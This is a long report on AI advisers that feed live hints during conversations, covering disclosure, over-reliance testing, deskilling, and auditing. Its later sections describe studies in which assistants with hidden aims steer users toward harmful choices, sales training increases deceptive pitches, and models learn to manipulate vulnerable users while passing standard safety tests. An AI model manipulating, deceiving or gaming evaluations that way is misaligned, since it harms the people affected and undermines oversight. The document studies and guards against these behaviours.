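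Watermarks don't solve the problem either. Developers can embed one in synthetic speech, but it disappears when a person repeats the words in her own voice. A three-word hint is also too short to carry a detectable pattern in its wording.

A developer could still adapt the idea by having the adviser recognise questions about hidden help, refuse to draft a denial, and show the seller a truthful answer instead. The seller could ignore that answer and lie, but the product would not have written the lie.

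### What disclosure costs

Honest users have a reason to hesitate before disclosing. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI. The experiments involved more than 3,000 participants, according to a summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026). Disclosure made the use of AI seem less legitimate, and trust fell whether or not participants already suspected that AI had been used. Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. But in their last experiment, trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person disclosed it. This is the most direct evidence on whether being found out is worse than disclosing, and it favours disclosure.

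*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) examined how labelling a message as AI-assisted affects people's view of the sender. Participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, then read a message from him. ChatGPT wrote all the messages, but only some were labelled "parts of this message were written with the help of AI", so any difference in how participants saw John came from the label, not the wording.

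In the first study, 119 people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to communicate as John did. The researchers divided the rating for a warm person by the sum of both ratings, so a score of 0.5 means people could infer nothing about John's warmth from the message. An apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it. The second study asked 280 people to rate John's warmth from 1 to 7.

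| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that an AI label weakens a message as evidence of character, whether the message is kind or unkind. The results for thanks and apologies support this strongly. The small gains for boasts and blame were not statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether the label protects people who send unkind messages. The label did lower ratings of the sender's competence across the four messages, from 4.70 to 4.09. When participants explained why he might have used AI, they mostly said he needed help finding words, and very few took it as a sign of bad character.

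An apology that a manager reads off a screen is weaker evidence of his own thought, so the lower rating is not simply prejudice.

A fuller disclosure might do less damage to credibility. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, and asked them about a teacher who uses AI to draft feedback on an essay and another who uses it to help mark a quiz. One teacher said he would always tell his students. Another expected students to dismiss the feedback as AI-generated, but was willing to disclose AI marking when he could explain the rubric behind it. A third accepted disclosure for assessment but resisted it for welcome notes and personal remarks.

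The student cared most about whether the teacher had read the work, and accepted AI wording that expressed the teacher's judgment but not pasted feedback. Discovering undisclosed AI use would be a reason for the student to go to someone else for help. Farooq and colleagues suggest replacing a bare AI label with a statement of what the teacher did, such as which rubric she marked against and which comments she rewrote. They have not tested whether this preserves trust, and one student's views can't be generalized to other students.

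It is hard to say honestly that you reviewed advice you received live. A teacher can review written feedback overnight, but a tutor who hears a suggestion during a lesson has only a second or two to consider it. She can say that she chose whether to use a suggestion, or that she checked the adviser's facts before the lesson, if she did. She usually can't claim to have reviewed each answer.

No published experiment appears to have measured the downsides of disclosing live advice in spoken conversation. Khadpe's studies tested labels on written messages, and the teachers in Punjab were discussing imagined cases. Disclosure might matter less in speech because a listener can also judge warmth from a voice and a face, or more because each glance at a screen may remind her of the adviser. A useful trial would give the same hints to two groups of speakers, have only one group disclose them, and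 then reveal the hidden help to half of the listeners who had not been told.

### When silence pays

If disclosure lowers trust, voluntary rules give an advantage to people who ignore them. Let *d* be the trust someone loses by disclosing, *e* the trust they lose if they are found out, and *p* the chance of being found out. Staying silent loses them *p* × *e* on average, which is less than *d* whenever *p* is smaller than *d* ÷ *e*. If being found out loses twice as much trust as disclosing, a purely self-interested seller will stay silent unless she expects to be caught more than half the time. Detection is rarely that likely, as the cyranoid experiments showed, so a heavier penalty for being found out does little by itself.

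One reply is to make notices universal. If every agent in a call centre has the same adviser and the company announces it, the announcement doesn't single out the honest ones. According to Dibia, earlier research found that people penalise AI-written content mainly when they believe that only some of it comes from AI. A universal notice would reduce that uncertainty but might not remove the penalty, since Schilke and Reimann found one even when disclosure was compulsory. The company might also lose customers to a competitor that says nothing, so a rule for the whole industry would work better than one company's promise. People also stop reading notices they see everywhere, which is a reason to reserve them for material help.

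Shared rules suit smaller groups. Two companies negotiating a contract could agree that both may use AI advisers to look up facts but not to draft replies or analyse voices. Neither side loses face by admitting that it uses an adviser, and a side without one knows it may get one. The agreement depends on good faith, because neither side can see the other's earpiece or overlay.

A duty to disclose AI assistance can reveal a disability, and so can a medical exception to that duty. The rule should therefore exempt modest functions for everyone, such as captions, name prompts and reminders to let others speak. It should not exempt sales arguments that an AI suggests to a disabled seller, because the customer has the same interest in knowing about them whether or not the seller is disabled. A user who needs help composing sentences could say "I use a communication aid that suggests wording" without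 explaining why.

Operators can also change the incentives directly. Keeping records and checking a sample of calls makes hidden use of an adviser more likely to be discovered. An employer can reduce what agents lose by being honest by giving those who disclose the same sales credit as other agents and not blaming them when a customer asks to continue without the adviser.

### Two sample notices

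An agent could say this at the start of a customer call, before switching the adviser on:

> "I'd like to use software that follows our conversation and suggests replies on my screen. Some suggestions are meant to help me sell you a plan, and I decide which to use. Is that all right? If not, I'll leave it off, and your price and service will be the same."

The notice takes less than half a minute, which limits what it can cover. It omits the developer's name and the storage period, which the company has to supply separately as part of getting consent to process the customer's voice. It also omits how often the suggestions are wrong. The customer won't know which sentences are the agent's own unless she asks. "I decide which ones to use" is true only if the employer allows agents to reject suggestions without penalty. If it doesn't, the agent should leave those words out and the company should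 reconsider the policy.

A coach could send this before a first session and repeat the main point aloud when it begins:

> "During our sessions I sometimes use an AI tool that listens and suggests questions for me to ask. I don't use it for encouragement or for my opinion of your progress. You can ask me anytime whether a question came from the tool. We can also work without it, today or in every session, and you don't need to give a reason."

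The coaching notice promises more than the customer notice, because a client may value a coach's encouragement as evidence of what the coach really thinks. Only the coach can see the screen, so the client has to trust her to keep the promise. The notice leaves out how well the coach would manage without the tool, which matters to a client paying for her experience, and what the tool remembers between sessions. The wording assumes an adult client and ordinary coaching. A child's parents would need their own version, and in Illinois a therapist could not rely on this notice to make live suggestions lawful.

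## Testing for over-reliance and reducing it

When a seller tells a customer "I decide which suggestions to use," her employer can test that claim. She may repeat a wrong hint even though she is free to reject it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, leads to errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem the system did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses both terms. A seller makes an error of commission if she reads out an outdated price, and an error of omission if she forgets to mention a cancellation fee because no reminder appeared.

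The usual explanation for over-reliance is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) traces this explanation to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. Busy people put little effort into checking a source that is usually right. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that language models' false statements are as fluent and confident as their true ones. It also treats over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling, so a person who says she distrusts her adviser can still over-rely on it.

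Live advice probably makes automation bias worse because the advised person has only a second or two to judge a hint while listening to the counterpart and planning her own sentence. She is also under social pressure to answer, and rejecting a hint prolongs the silence, while accepting a wrong one may have no consequences until later. If the advice is covert, the counterpart can't question its source either. A customer has more reason to ask a seller to check when she hears "The computer says it's waterproof" than when she hears "It's waterproof."

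### Two measures of reliance

Accuracy can rise even though a person follows bad advice, so a test has to look at the cases where the person and the adviser disagree. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures, which researchers call relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Plainer names are the repair share and the survival share:

- Repair share = errors the person corrects after correct advice ÷ all errors where the advice was correct
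- Survival share = correct judgements the person keeps after wrong advice ÷ all correct judgements where the advice was wrong

The survival share and the repair share should both be as close to 100% as possible. A low survival share means over-reliance, and a low repair share means the person ignores good advice.

Suppose an agent answers 100 product questions, first alone and then after seeing the adviser's hint. The numbers are invented, and we assume that her answer stays the same when she and the adviser are both right or both wrong.

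| Agent alone | Advice | Cases | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 21 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 81 |

Alone, she is right in 68 of 100 cases. When the advice is correct, she fixes 21 of 24 errors, a repair share of 87.5%. When it is wrong, she keeps only 4 of 12 correct judgements, a survival share of 33.3%. Her accuracy rises by 13 points to 81%, but the advice causes 8 errors she would not have made alone.

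The advice is right in 80 cases, so her judgement adds only one correct answer to what her employer would get if she read out every hint. If she had given the right answer whenever either she or the advice had it, she would have scored 92.

A second agent is also right in 68 cases without advice, but he switches in 15 of the 24 cases where the advice is right and keeps his own answer in 10 of the 12 where it is wrong. He also scores 81, but with 2 new errors instead of 8. An employer who compares only accuracy can't tell these agents apart. If a wrong answer about a medicine does more harm than an unhelpful one, the second agent is much safer.

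*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pattern with real data from 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer to each, with its sources, and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 errors and made 23 new ones. Their repair share was 64.3% and their survival share 64.6%, so they resisted wrong advice far better than the invented agent does. The researchers did not plant any of the system's errors.

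Their resistance depended heavily on the sources. Physicians kept 23 of 25 correct judgements when they thought no source supported the wrong answer, but only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by an answer may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result suggests that adding a source to a hint may not make it safer, as designers might hope.

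### Running a test with planted errors

An operator could test for over-reliance by planting wrong hints in a simulation and counting how often people follow them. Waiting for the adviser to make its own mistakes is slower, and nobody would know what each person would have said alone. The people on the other side of the simulated conversation must be actors or colleagues who know about the test. A real customer might buy the wrong product because of a planted error, and her agreement to the use of an adviser doesn't cover advice the operator knows to be false.

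Asking people to answer before they see a hint gives both measures directly, as in the dermatology study. It also interrupts the conversation and makes people think first, which may itself reduce over-reliance. A more realistic test divides the questions at random, so that each one reaches some people with no hint, some with a correct hint and some with a wrong one. Let *a* be accuracy with no hint, *c* accuracy with correct hints and *w* accuracy with wrong hints. If correct hints never spoil a right answer and wrong hints never fix a wrong one, then:

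- Repair share = (*c* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *a*)
- Survival share = *w* ÷ *a*

For example, suppose agents are right 68% of the time alone, 96% with correct hints and 23% with wrong ones. The repair share is then (0.96 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 87.5%, and the survival share is 0.23 ÷ 0.68, or about 34%.

A call centre could run the test like this:

1. Two experts write questions based on common calls and agree on the right answers.
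2. They write wrong hints that resemble the adviser's real mistakes, such as an old price or the warranty terms for a similar model. Absurd errors would make the agents look better than they are.
3. The call centre tells agents that the exercise tests the adviser as well as them, that some hints may be wrong, and that managers won't use individual results for discipline.
4. Each agent takes 30 questions from an actor, 10 without a hint, 14 with a correct hint and 6 with a wrong one. The hints arrive on the usual screen after the usual delay.
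5. For some of the questions without a hint, the adviser is on but silent, while for others it is off. If agents do worse when it is on, they may be taking its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.
6. Afterwards, the experts go through every planted error with the agents, so that nobody repeats one to a customer.

The number of wrong hints matters more than the total number of questions. In the invented example, the survival share is based on 12 cases, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 65%. Twenty agents each given six wrong hints would produce 120 cases, and they would have answered about 82 of these correctly on their own. That is enough to compare two designs if the difference is large, but not to rank individual agents.

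In this test, 30% of the hints are wrong, which should be far more than in daily use. This may make the agents suspicious, and the warning at the start adds to their suspicion. The survival share is therefore likely to be higher in a simulation than in daily use.

### Professionals who received wrong advice

The clearest recent experiments have involved physicians. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

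Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment, and 18.3 points for the single most likely diagnosis. These gaps overstate how much worse the physicians with flawed advice did than they would have done alone, because the comparison group benefited from good advice. Still, neither training nor the freedom to ignore the AI was enough protection in the trial, even with an average of twelve and a half minutes per case.

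Experience reduces over-reliance on AI advice but doesn't eliminate it. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms and 12 of the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The paper also describes a study by Gaube and colleagues, in which humans wrote all the advice but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy under either label, so excessive respect for machines can't be the whole explanation.

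In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, 29 correctly and 38 wrongly. Wrong switches made up about 7% of assessments with or without time pressure, but time pressure appeared to make these errors more severe. The 7% can't be compared with a survival share, because it counts all assessments and not just those where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. The researchers also had too little data left to test the result formally.

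Wrong advice does less damage when it is rare. In a trial of AI assistance for lung pathology, the system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists were misled into adopting its error in 12, or 0.2% of the total (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026)). An operator should therefore consider both the adviser's error rate and the survival share. Someone who resists only a third of wrong hints may do little harm if the adviser is wrong once in 500 questions, but a great deal if it is wrong once in eight.

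None of these professionals had to keep a conversation going while they decided, so their results probably understate over-reliance on live advice. Nobody can say by how much until someone runs the same experiment with spoken hints.

### Influence on people who distrust the adviser

People also pick up words and topics from the advice they receive, which a test that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't measure. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two experiments on this effect. In the first, 97 people answered customer complaints with help from a version of ChatGPT instructed to be either empathic or formal. Each person then talked about the task with an interviewer for about five minutes, without the AI. On average, their utterances contained 3.00 words that had appeared in messages from the version they used, and 2.79 that had appeared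 in messages from the other version. The difference is statistically significant but small, about one extra word in every five utterances.

In the second experiment, 20 teams (69 people) spent 40 minutes on a puzzle by video call while an AI "Puzzle Master" played recorded messages at fixed intervals. Some teams heard useful hints and others heard misleading or irrelevant ones, in either a human or a robotic voice. The researchers tracked what teams called the objects in the puzzle before and after the voice named them.

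After the voice used a term for a central part of the puzzle, the teams' use of that term rose by 6 percentage points on average, beyond any general drift in their vocabulary. The rise was 15 points when the voice was human and the hints were useful. Teams also talked more about whatever the voice had just mentioned. They did this even though they generally distrusted it and 77% of participants did not consider it part of the team.

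Riedl and colleagues conclude that teams with an unhelpful AI resisted its terms for central things but still adopted its terms for minor ones. Their regression results support the claim about minor terms, showing a rise of about 11 points. They support the claim about central terms only when the AI had a robotic voice. When an unhelpful AI sounded human, the estimated rise for central terms was also about 11 points. These estimates are rough because each combination of voice and hints had just five teams.

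The whole team heard this voice, but only one person hears a covert adviser. The counterpart would pick up the adviser's terms second-hand from that person, and the experiment doesn't show how strong that effect would be. It does show that distrust is poor protection against influence. A negotiator who ignores every figure his adviser suggests may still call the other side's request "the extra charge" because the adviser did. An operator could check for this by comparing the wording of simulated conversations with and without the adviser.

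### What happens to unaided skill

People who rely on live assistance may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025). During this examination of the bowel, software can mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen as the camera moves. Four Polish centres introduced the software in late 2021 and used it in some examinations but not others. The researchers looked only at examinations without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

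Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4% afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than the software could have caused the fall. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, lists time trends, changes in the patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations, but still treats the result as an early signal. The review found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this study. Zhou notes that it is unclear how all the patients in the later group came to be examined without AI, and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly, and the number of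 advanced ones hardly changed.

The result is harder to dismiss because the share of women fell from 62% among the earlier patients to 55% among the later ones. Doctors find more adenomas in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before, 39.5% during and 36.3% after. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and the group was gaining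 experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss.

In the Polish study, doctors were still using AI in other examinations, while in the Norwegian study they had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. If so, it is still a problem with live advisers, because the people they advise will often alternate between working with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did. An agent whose customers can refuse the adviser will switch between advised and unadvised calls all day, and the customers who refuse could get worse service than they would have had before the company bought the adviser.

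In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to treating any such fall as a harm in itself. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, professionals practise that part less and direct their attention elsewhere. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if employers let professionals lose skills they need when the tool is absent or wrong. The Polish researchers replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

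### Remedies, and which ones fit a conversation

A good remedy raises the survival share without lowering the repair share by much, but many remedies fail to do this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of three interventions. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but people generally accepted less advice overall rather than getting better at telling good advice from bad. An operator should measure both shares before and after any change.

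| Remedy | Evidence | Does it fit a conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Reduces over-reliance in slower tasks | Only as a check after the person has spoken |
| Showing uncertainty | Helped physicians in one trial | Yes, if the signal is simple and arrives with the hint |
| Fewer hints | No direct test, but fewer chances to go wrong | Yes |
| Advice only on request | Mostly design proposals | Yes, with some delay |
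| Practice without the system | Proposed, not tested | Yes, because it happens between conversations |
| Permission to pause | Extra time alone doesn't reliably help | Where a pause is normal |

Of these, *answering first* has the best record in slower work. People who must commit to an answer before they see the AI's have something to compare it with. The case for answering first is weaker under time pressure. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure responded faster, and with similar accuracy, when the advice came first. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial of physicians by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

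An AI adviser could stay silent until the person it advises has answered, and prompt them only if it disagrees. For example, a customer service agent might say that customers have 30 days to return a phone, then see "14 days for this model" and correct herself. She still uses her own judgement, and the customer learns that her answer needed checking. Because the other party usually hears the first answer, this approach suits facts that can be corrected during the conversation, but not remarks that do immediate harm.

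*Showing uncertainty* helped in a randomised trial of 72 physicians with AI training, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. As in the earlier trial, three of six recommendations contained deliberate errors, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation, both based on the average of three other models' judgements. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

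The trial can't show whether the general figure or the traffic light caused the effect. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than mistakes that many models share, and a green light on a shared mistake could do the same harm as a convincing source did in the dermatology study. A live adviser would need the rating before giving the hint, and waiting for three more models could delay the hint too long. Still, a colour on a screen or a different tone in an earpiece takes almost no time to notice. The operator can give the general accuracy figure in training.

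Explanations are a poor substitute for a signal of uncertainty. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases when it had no explanation and in 37.7% when it had one. People who receive advice during a conversation also have no time to read an explanation while they are speaking.

*Giving fewer hints* is the simplest remedy, and it works best if the operator removes those that cause the most errors relative to the number they correct. In the invented example, suppose one topic accounts for 6 of the 12 cases where the advice is wrong and the agent's own judgement is right, but only 4 of the 24 where the advice is right and the agent's judgement is wrong. If the operator blocks hints on that topic and the agent behaves as before on the rest, the agent corrects about 17.5 errors instead of 21 and makes 4 new ones instead of 8. Accuracy is about 81.5%,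 slightly higher than before. The operator has to tell agents which topics are blocked, or they may take silence for approval.

*Advice only on request* keeps hints away from people who already know what to say, which protects correct judgements they are sure of. *Understood* (2025), a mixed-reality conversation aid for adults with ADHD, puts the help control outside the user's direct view, so that they have to look for it, and removes each suggestion after a short time. Its designers added both features because clinicians worried that users would become dependent. But people tend to ask when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to spot a wrong answer. The physicians in Pakistan chose whether to consult ChatGPT, and its errors still lowered their scores.

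*Practice without the system* takes no time from the conversation. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. Nobody has shown that this prevents a loss of skill, but it would at least reveal one. An operator could also use these sessions to measure the unaided accuracy needed for the planted-error test.

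Permission to pause gives people more time, but extra time doesn't always reduce over-reliance. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people who faced higher stakes deliberated longer but still deferred more to wrong advice, though the difference in deference was only a trend. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* mentions an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first answer for the AI's. Someone who spends a pause rereading the hint may just become more comfortable with it.

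A pause is more useful if the person consults something other than the adviser. An agent can say "Let me check that for you" and open the product manual, and a nurse can ask a colleague. Customers and patients expect this, so it is rarely awkward. Employers have to allow for these pauses when they set targets for call length, since an agent who loses her bonus for long calls will read out the hint instead. On a first date or in a heated negotiation, pausing to look something up would seem odd or put the person at a disadvantage, so the operator or user has to rely on fewer hints and on advice given only on request.

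## Checking, recording and auditing the advice

A sales agent can catch a wrong price from her AI adviser by pausing to check the product manual. But the manual won't help her spot an accurate hint that benefits someone other than her or her customer. The customer can't see the hints, so someone else has to check what the adviser suggests and why.

### Whose goals the adviser serves

In a sales call, four parties have an interest in each hint. The seller wants to earn her commission and avoid blame for a bad sale. Her employer wants revenue without too many cancellations. The developer wants the employer to renew its subscription, and higher sales are the easiest way to show that the product works. The customer wants a plan that suits her, or perhaps no plan, but she has no influence over the adviser's training or instructions.

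Suppose the developer trains the adviser on past calls and counts every sale as a success, including sales to customers who agreed because they had misunderstood the contract. If confused customers say yes more often when the seller moves straight to payment, the adviser will learn to suggest payment at signs of confusion, although nobody wrote that rule. "Ask for her card" looks harmless on its own, and the seller may never notice that it tends to appear when customers are confused.

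In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model for sales makes it less honest. Two small language models wrote sales pitches for electronics, and simulated customers chose their favorites. El and Zou trained the models on the winning pitches and the customers' comments, then had another model check new pitches against the product descriptions. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60% for a Llama model and from 0.91% to 1.27% for a Qwen model. The trained Llama model beat its untrained version in 55.9% of contests, while the trained Qwen model won only 50.5%.

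The paper's abstract correctly reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama, but this amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. The Qwen model also became less honest while selling hardly any better, so the experiment doesn't show that dishonesty caused the sales gains. Still, a developer who tracks only sales would miss the decline in honesty, which occurred even when the researchers explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

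A conflict can also come from a sponsorship deal. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, give the example of a sponsored product that costs more than an otherwise equal one. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated their experiments on twelve models and found that a short instruction from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except when the products were harmful. The paper calls for policy to address those cases. In a live conversation, the customer cannot give the seller's adviser such an instruction. The seller or her employer could, but they may earn more by leaving the preference in place.

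An adviser that serves its user can still harm the person the user is dealing with. The Transmitter describes a 2026 study in which 11 models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did, and participants trusted the flattering answers more. A manager who consults an adviser during a dispute with an employee may therefore hear mostly that he is right, and may rate the product highly because of it.

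### How far an adviser can steer its user

Experiments on writing assistants suggest that people usually can't spot slanted advice, which makes these conflicts matter more. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. A suggestion appeared about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused, which is close to the delay of a live hint.

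People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone. Haste explains only part of this effect, because people who spent four to six minutes writing also leaned towards the assistant's view. Participants' own attitudes also shifted slightly, by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those without an assistant. Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed.

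Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the first experiment, on standardised testing in schools, had 1,485 participants. People who received biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect.

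In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about one of four topics, such as the death penalty. Those with a biased assistant moved towards its view, while the control group did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman, said that "nothing helped", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. An operator therefore can't deal with a slanted adviser by telling staff to be careful. It also can't assume that a hint the agent ignored had no influence.

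Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied decisions rather than opinions in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about purchases or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One version of the assistant was neutral, another had a hidden aim of steering the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics. The researchers counted a harmful shift when someone moved from the good option to a harmful one, or between harmful ones.

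| Assistant | Harmful shifts, purchases | Harmful shifts, emotional problems | Users who found it helpful, purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 97.5% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.8% |
| Hidden aim plus tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 78.9% |

In open comments about purchases, 13.2% of people who used the assistant with a hidden aim mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also used the added tactics. The figures for purchases come from the paper's detailed results, and its abstract gives slightly different ones.

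Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm without sophisticated tactics. That assistant was less simple than this suggests, because its prompt also included the participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the weaknesses that went with them. Still, any operator could write such a prompt. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to live advice, because nobody risked real money and a ten-turn chat gives far more opportunity for persuasion than a three-word hint. None of the three teams tested speech or measured what a steered user then did to somebody else.

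### Tests before use

An operator should test the adviser in simulated conversations and score how much it helps the advised person separately from how much it harms the counterpart. The test should use the operator's real instructions, since a line about sales targets could change the advice. Experts need to decide in advance what counts as harm. In a sales test, harm could mean that the customer buys an unsuitable plan or can't correctly state the price and notice period afterwards.

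Each scenario should come in pairs that differ only in the counterpart. For example, an actor could play a customer who understands the contract in one call and one who confuses the monthly price with the total in the other. A good adviser would suggest more explanation in the second call. Here are invented results for two versions of an adviser, each tested on 100 such pairs:

| | Version A | Version B |
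|---|---|---|
| Sales to customers who understood | 30 | 33 |
| Sales to confused customers | 12 | 27 |
| All sales | 42 | 60 |
| Unsuitable sales | 5 | 17 |
| Suitable sales | 37 | 43 |

Version B makes 18 more sales than version A, but 12 of them are unsuitable. Because it also makes more suitable sales, a combined score could favour it if the operator gave too little weight to harm. The operator can avoid this by setting a separate limit, such as rejecting any version with more than five unsuitable sales. Version B would then fail regardless of its total sales.

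General safety tests are unlikely to catch this kind of harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users. In one experiment, only 2% of the users would reward a model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their background and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. Models trained this way often scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than they had before the training.

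The researchers also tried using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. A buyer should therefore ask a developer for results from realistic conversations with vulnerable counterparts, not just a description of how it filtered its data. The operator should also keep some test scenarios secret so that the developer can't train the adviser to pass them.

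### Controls during the conversation

Checking a hint before it appears adds to a delay already estimated at about 1.3 seconds for LlamaPIE, the in-ear adviser. No published study seems to have timed such checks in a live adviser. The estimates below for a second model use the laptop speeds its designers reported, and the other estimates are rough guesses.

| Control | Added delay | What it misses |
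|---|---|---|
| List of barred words and topics | A few milliseconds | Harmful hints on permitted topics |
| Second model checks a three-word hint | 26 to 70 ms | Mistakes that both models share |
| Second model checks a 30-word suggestion | About 2.8 seconds | Mistakes that both models share |
| Supervisor approves each hint | About 2 seconds | Harm that only the wider conversation reveals |
| Supervisor watches and interrupts | None | The hint that the person has already spoken |
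| Stop button | None | Everything before someone presses it |

*Barred topics* should be those where a wrong hint would do serious harm, such as medicine doses or a customer's legal rights. The operator should block them before the hint writer starts, which also saves time. People can raise a barred topic in unexpected words, so the operator needs to regularly add new phrasings from real conversations to the list.

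A second model can read each hint and block it if necessary. A small model takes about 26 ms to give a one-word verdict and a larger one about 70 ms, if it has already processed the conversation. Checking delays long suggestions much more, because they must be complete before they can be checked, whereas unchecked suggestions can be displayed as the model writes them. At 14.2 tokens a second, a suggestion of 30 words, or about 40 tokens, takes 2.8 seconds to write. Faster servers would shorten this, but short hints will always be quicker to check.

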